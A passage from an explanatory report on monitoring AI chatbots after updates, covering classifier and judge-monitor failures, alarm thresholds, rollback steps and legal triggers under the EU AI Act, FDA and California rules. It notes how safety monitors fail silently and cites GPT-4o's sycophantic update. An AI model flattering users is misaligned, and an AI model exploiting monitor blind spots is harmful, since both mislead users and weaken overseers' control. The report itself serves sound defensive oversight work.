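The gain in speed was modest. In one test, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder from step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average was about step 450. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm. In an image test, a method without labels raised no alarm during the period studied. For the chatbot, a good judge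 would save some time, but how soon the company learned of a problem would still depend largely on the supply of human labels.

The option that takes the least work is to monitor the distribution of a safety classifier's scores without estimating its errors. Leong compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using four classifiers and five kinds of shift. The monitor detected 87% of the shifts without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. When it used the most recent 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a shift. But the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so the test measured how well the monitor detects a large change in content, not whether it can detect a classifier becoming less accurate.

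Leong also found that false alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic unless the alarm level was reset using representative traffic. Some reasoning models, when used as monitors, used up their whole output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. The software then recorded a default score, which made this fault harder to see. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Because a broken monitor may make a chatbot look safe, a company should count missing scores separately and raise an alarm when they increase.

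### When the alarm threshold stops working

New inputs can make a judge's cut-off useless even if the judge still ranks replies correctly. Suppose harmful replies score about 0.6, acceptable ones score about 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5. If a new writing style lowers every score by 0.2, the harmful replies still score higher than the acceptable ones, but they now score about 0.4, so the monitor flags none of them.

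*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a partial version of this in a score that uses a model's internal signals to rate the harmful intent of prompts rather than replies. A random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one 98.5% of the time when the prompts were familiar, but 85.8% of the time when they were paraphrased. F1, a measure that combines misses and false flags and has a maximum of 1, fell further at the original cut-off, from 0.925 to 0.734. Choosing a new cut-off with labelled data raised it only to 0.769, so the weaker ranking probably caused most of the drop.

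The cut-off was more clearly the problem on another set of prompts, where the score still ranked 85% of pairs correctly. The cut-off had been set to flag a fixed share of harmless prompts, and it caught only 3% of the harmful ones. Resetting it for the new prompts would have raised that to 25%.

Validation that compares only matched pairs can also overstate how well a judge separates harmful replies from acceptable ones, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) explains. Suppose a judge gives a harmful reply about chest pain 0.3 and an acceptable one 0.2, and a harmful reply about an allergic reaction 0.9 and an acceptable one 0.8. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful chest-pain reply also flags the acceptable allergy reply.

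Sometimes the ranking fails too, and then no cut-off can help. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested detectors of hazardous requests that combine images and text. On a benchmark they weren't trained on, the detectors ranked only 48% to 67% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Even with the best cut-off for that benchmark, they caught only 7% to 15% of the hazards, compared with 34% to 89% for detectors trained on it.

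The chatbot's owner can tell these cases apart by labelling a random sample of recent replies from the whole range of scores. If the harmful replies still score higher than the harmless ones, a new cut-off may be enough. If they don't, the owner needs a new judge and shouldn't trust the old one's harm rates since the change.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that a number has crossed a line. The following order starts with the cheapest checks and leaves the most disruptive decision until last:

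1. **Confirm that the change is real.** Compare it with the noise floor, repeat the measurement, and check for missing scores or a changed judge. If people reviewed every emergency reply and the true average were 20 harmful outputs a day, a count of 30 or more would occur by chance on about eight days a year. A count of 39 or more would occur about once in 25 years.
2. **Locate the slice.** Break the results down by symptom, language, server and software version, and replay the fixed prompts. Some slice will always look bad by chance if there are enough of them, so confirm the result on new data from that slice.
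3. **Read a sample.** Include replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Fifty random replies are usually enough to reveal a fault that affects 6% of them. Reading may also reveal a harm that nobody had defined.
4. **Score for harm.** Have people apply the written definition to a random sample from the slice, without knowing which version wrote each reply. Estimate the rise in the harm rate, with an interval, and compare it with the tolerance.
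5. **Decide whether to roll back.** If the company can't yet rule out a rise larger than the tolerance, it should apply the same standard as before release, which means returning to the old model.

Rolling back removes only the harm that the new model caused. In the example with 39 harmful outputs a day, if the replay confirmed that the new model caused the higher error rate, a rollback would reduce the number to 30. Ten of those 30 would come from the increase in emergencies, which is enough to use up the company's harm budget of 10 a day. To reduce them, the company would have to improve the old model or send some emergencies to a nurse. Xie lists other responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit and suspending a feature.

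### Acting before the analysis is finished

The five steps may take days, while users keep receiving the new model's replies. Suppose they take three days, and early figures suggest wrong advice has risen from 2% to 6% of emergencies, or 40 extra harmful outputs a day. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the rise is real, waiting would lead to 60 extra harmful outputs on average. A needless rollback would deprive users of the new model's improvements for three days. The company should roll back immediately if the main improvement is a friendlier style, but the decision is much harder if the new model also corrected dangerous advice about medicine doses.

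A single confirmed reply can justify acting at once if the harm is severe enough. If the chatbot has given someone instructions for a lethal overdose, the company can intervene before it knows how often this happens. Rapidly growing exposure is also a good reason to act quickly, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025. The case for acting quickly is stronger if the alarm comes soon after a change the company can easily reverse. Legal deadlines, which the next section covers, may matter too.

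The early response can be smaller than a full rollback. OpenAI, for example, edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it withdrew the sycophantic update. The chatbot's owner could show a fixed message telling users to call an ambulance whenever they describe emergency symptoms. This would alarm some people unnecessarily, but the owner could introduce it in minutes without knowing what had gone wrong.

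The company should decide before release which findings will trigger an immediate response and who can order it, because the people on duty may otherwise wait until they are certain. After a rollback, the company should save the new model's replies and keep the model running in a shadow test. Otherwise it will lose the evidence it needs to find the cause.

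## Deciding whether a change triggers a legal duty

Under laws on changes to AI systems, whether an update creates a legal duty depends mostly on how the new version differs from what a company documented or a regulator approved. The harm rate is only part of the evidence, because a harmless update can create a duty and a harmful one may create none.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

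The EU AI Act sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Before selling one, the provider (roughly, the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must complete a conformity assessment. This is a documented check against those requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, logging and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

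Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification in either of these cases:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements.
- The change alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

The definition has no numerical threshold and leaves some doubt about how much evidence is needed. Article 3(23) covers changes by which compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" it. A company that follows the recital would reassess whenever it can't rule out a breach, as with a non-inferiority test, while one that follows the article's narrower wording could wait for evidence of a breach.

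Suppose the invented health chatbot counts as an emergency triage system, and its first assessment accepted the remaining risk because the chatbot gave wrong advice in only 2% of emergencies. An unplanned update that raised the rate to 6% would probably be a substantial modification. The restyled update probably would not be one, even though its total variation is 1. If the company started offering the chatbot as a tool for choosing medicine doses, its intended purpose would change even if every harm rate fell.

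Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after sale, changes the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is hard to classify. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, a provider retrains a hospital triage system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Stable accuracy can't settle the dispute, because the legal requirements also cover transparency and human oversight.

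Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. It can also matter whether the engineers changed the model or the system around it, since the Act has separate rules for each. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds components such as the interface. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while replacing an output filter changes only the system.

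Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper by the think tank CERRE. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found no official guidance on systems whose behaviour changes while they run. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

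### When the high-risk rules start

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date that applies to the chatbot would depend on whether it is a stand-alone triage system or a medical device.

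Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the chatbot went on sale in 2026, an update in 2029 could therefore bring it under the whole high-risk regime for the first time. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when an update would make them safer. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.)

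### Updates to general-purpose models

Separate EU rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules require developers to keep their technical documentation up to date. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further still counts as the same model.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for the modification.

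This threshold is easier to check than "substantial", but it measures computing power rather than changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training. The harmful update to the chatbot could therefore fall far below the threshold, however much damage it did.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must update the safety report for a model that poses systemic risk if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. Further training or access to new tools could do this by changing what the model can do. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.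 The Code sets no threshold for a "material" change.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The manufacturer must normally make a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's marketing submission. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe an earlier version of this idea as part of a shift from one-off approval to managing changes over a product's life.

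The FDA's guidance recommends three parts for a plan:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing, acceptance criteria and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect each other.

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release an update without another submission, but only if the update is within the plan and meets the criteria.

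Suppose the chatbot is a medical device. Its plan could allow retraining every three months if a non-inferiority test shows that the rate of wrong advice in every slice is less than 1 percentage point higher than in the authorised version. The harmful update would fail that test. A declared change envelope, which Usama and Qadir proposed, could provide further evidence that an update altered only what the plan allowed.

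A plan for retraining authorises a procedure that the company may run many times, so one good result is weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) ran each of 36 fine-tuning procedures 59 times. Most runs of one procedure produced a good detector of invented answers, but about one in five fell below the required standard, and some of these were little better than guessing. They also checked documentation for 300 published models and found no such failure rate in any of it. Even if all 59 runs succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, so the company should also test every retrained model before release.

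### Modified frontier models in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

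SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. Each developer therefore sets its own criteria, and outsiders can compare its conduct with them.

The risk assessments concern events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Wrong emergency advice to one person at a time would not normally qualify. If the chatbot's owner only used another company's frontier model through an API, the owner would have no duty to publish a report.

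### Reporting deadlines after an incident

A company may have to report an injury before it has established whether the model changed. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a provider generally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. US medical device manufacturers usually have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a short list of critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

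The company may therefore have to report before it has finished investigating. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to keep the withdrawn version after a rollback.

### Two numerical conventions that can disagree

Companies looking for a threshold sometimes borrow one from another field. Credit-risk teams use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants or scores still resemble those used to build a model. They sort both sets into categories and calculate

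PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares in category i. This equals KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P). By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a major one.

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow for statistical significance and small samples. An April 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to give this kind of enforcement low priority.

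Suppose a company updates a model that screens job applications from equal numbers of women and men.

| Invented job-screening model | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Men selected | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| All applicants selected | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| PSI for all decisions, compared with the old model | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Lower selection rate divided by the higher | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

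Update A leaves the overall shares unchanged, so its PSI is zero, but it fails the four-fifths rule because 40/60 is 0.67. For update B, the PSI is

(0.25 − 0.50) ln(0.25/0.50) + (0.75 − 0.50) ln(0.75/0.50) = 0.27,

which counts as a major change, although both groups have the same selection rate. Calculating the PSI separately for women and men wouldn't reveal the problem with update A, since each group's PSI would be only 0.04.

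The population stability index (PSI) cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 aren't tied to any consequence. If the health chatbot's rate of wrong advice rises from 2% to 6% of emergencies, the PSI is 0.046, which is classed as "little change". The rate would have to reach about 8.6% to cross 0.1 and about 14% to cross 0.25. The PSI also depends on sample size. With ten categories and two samples of 100 observations each from an unchanged population, it averages about 0.18.

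The four-fifths rule compares outcomes for people, but it works badly for rare harms. If a chatbot gave wrong advice to 2% of men and 20% of women with emergency symptoms, the rates of acceptable advice would be 98% and 80%. The ratio is 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold, so the chatbot would pass even though women were ten times as likely to get wrong advice.

### A fall in urgent-care recommendations

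Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) describe a case much like that of the invented chatbot in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on deliberately bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the number of replies that recommended urgent care fell from 27 (29.0%) to 10 (10.8%).

The control was another copy trained in the same way on correct advice. It recommended urgent care in 36.6% of cases, not a significant change from the original. The bad advice, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore seems to have caused the fall. In a separate test on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, training on bad advice cut the rate from 46.2% to 2.2%.

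The researchers had set 10 percentage points as the threshold for a shift that needed explaining. The fall of 18.3 points exceeded it, but its 95% interval was 8.6 to 29.0 points, so it would have narrowly failed a stricter rule that required the whole interval to exceed the threshold. The scoring rule searched for phrases about urgency, so it may have missed suitable advice that was worded differently.

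Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that whether an update needs a new assessment is a legal decision, and even a clear fall in the rate of urgent-care recommendations doesn't settle it. For a real product, someone would have to compare the new rate with the accuracy and risks that the first assessment accepted. The original model here recommended urgent care in fewer than a third of urgent cases, so it would have been a poor choice for emergency advice even before the update.

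The researchers also argue that companies should explain how an update changed a model's behaviour. When they copied internal signals from one layer of the original model into the fine-tuned model, its rate of urgent-care recommendations recovered to 22.6%. Such evidence could help repair a model or investigate an incident, but the definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on which layer changed. The before-and-after rates and the control copy are more useful for deciding whether a change triggers a legal duty.

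### When an audit expires

A company that rents its model from another firm may not know that the model has changed. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model audit stays accurate that long by having language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose pitches were identical except for the founder's name and university.

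A year after an audit of four models in September 2025, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth, a version of GPT-4.1, had the same dated name and received the same prompts, but its overall pattern of bias was significantly different (p = 0.005). Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, but neither this nor any other single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence concerns the pattern as a whole. The 2025 records also lack the identifier of the model that actually replied.

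In all 16 runs, which included newer models, founders from elite universities received more money on average. But the bias took a different form in DeepSeek's newer model. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who relied on the old audit and checked only the amounts would have missed most of the bias.

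Facchini also examined the policies and contracts of six firms. The firms promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Facchini could compare promised with actual notice for two firms. Both had promised six months and gave three, though one of them, OpenAI, allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor, while the old name continued to work.

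Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes, as well as at fixed intervals, and labelling every reply with the model version that produced it. An audit triggered by a change depends on someone noticing the change, so the chatbot's owner should use a dated model version where possible, record the identifier returned with each reply, and keep rerunning its fixed prompts.

### Should a number trigger the duty?

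A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing its results that the change wasn't substantial. It also gives engineers a rule they can apply before every release. Choi and colleagues argue that regulators could set acceptance criteria for retrained models by stating the required performance and how often a training run may miss it.

It is hard to choose one numerical threshold for a legal duty that works for different systems. A rise of 1 percentage point in wrong advice could be intolerable in a system that handles emergencies but trivial in one that recommends films. A company could also stay below the threshold by choosing test prompts on which its model barely changes, or by splitting a large change into several small updates. The threshold would also miss a change to the system's intended purpose that leaves the model untouched, because the measured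 shift would be zero.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US government agencies should have to follow a new legal process when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. Because this trigger depends on the meaning of the change, it would catch a change in policy that a general measure of drift might miss, but people could disagree about when an update amends the rule.

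Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a second, lower threshold for telling users about changes that don't require reassessment. A doctor who has learned when to trust a system may need to know that its behaviour has changed, even if it still meets every requirement. But if the company announced every minor update, doctors might stop reading the notices.

A single threshold for all AI systems would be hard to defend. Thresholds for a particular system are more promising if the company and the regulator agree on them in advance, base them on harm, and compare every update with the version that the regulator accepted or that passed the first assessment. A change in the system's purpose should trigger a review regardless of the measurements.

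### What a defensible record contains

The company needs a record of its decision even when it concludes that no duty applies. Outsiders might not review that decision until something goes wrong, particularly in the EU, where providers carry out the conformity assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves.

Ciaperoni and colleagues provide a template that links each finding to its evidence, lists what remains unknown, and states that the report doesn't itself establish compliance. Choi and colleagues would add who chose the required standard and who accepted the risk of missing it. Caputo's proposed dossier for government systems covers purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Combining these with the tests described earlier, the record should contain:

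1. The exact old and new versions, what changed, who changed it and why.
2. The intended purpose, the version last assessed or authorised, and the changes planned at that time.
3. The definition of harm, the slices, the scoring rule and the tolerance, with the date and the name of whoever approved them.
4. The prompts, settings, sample sizes, noise floor and estimated error rates of the judge.
5. The results for every slice, with intervals, including failed runs and earlier candidates.
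6. The evidence about what caused the change, and any questions still open.
7. The legal provisions considered, the reasons why each did or didn't apply, and any disagreement among the people who decided.
8. The decision, any notices sent, and the events that would reopen it, such as a new model behind the same name.

The saved replies and model versions belong with the record. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.
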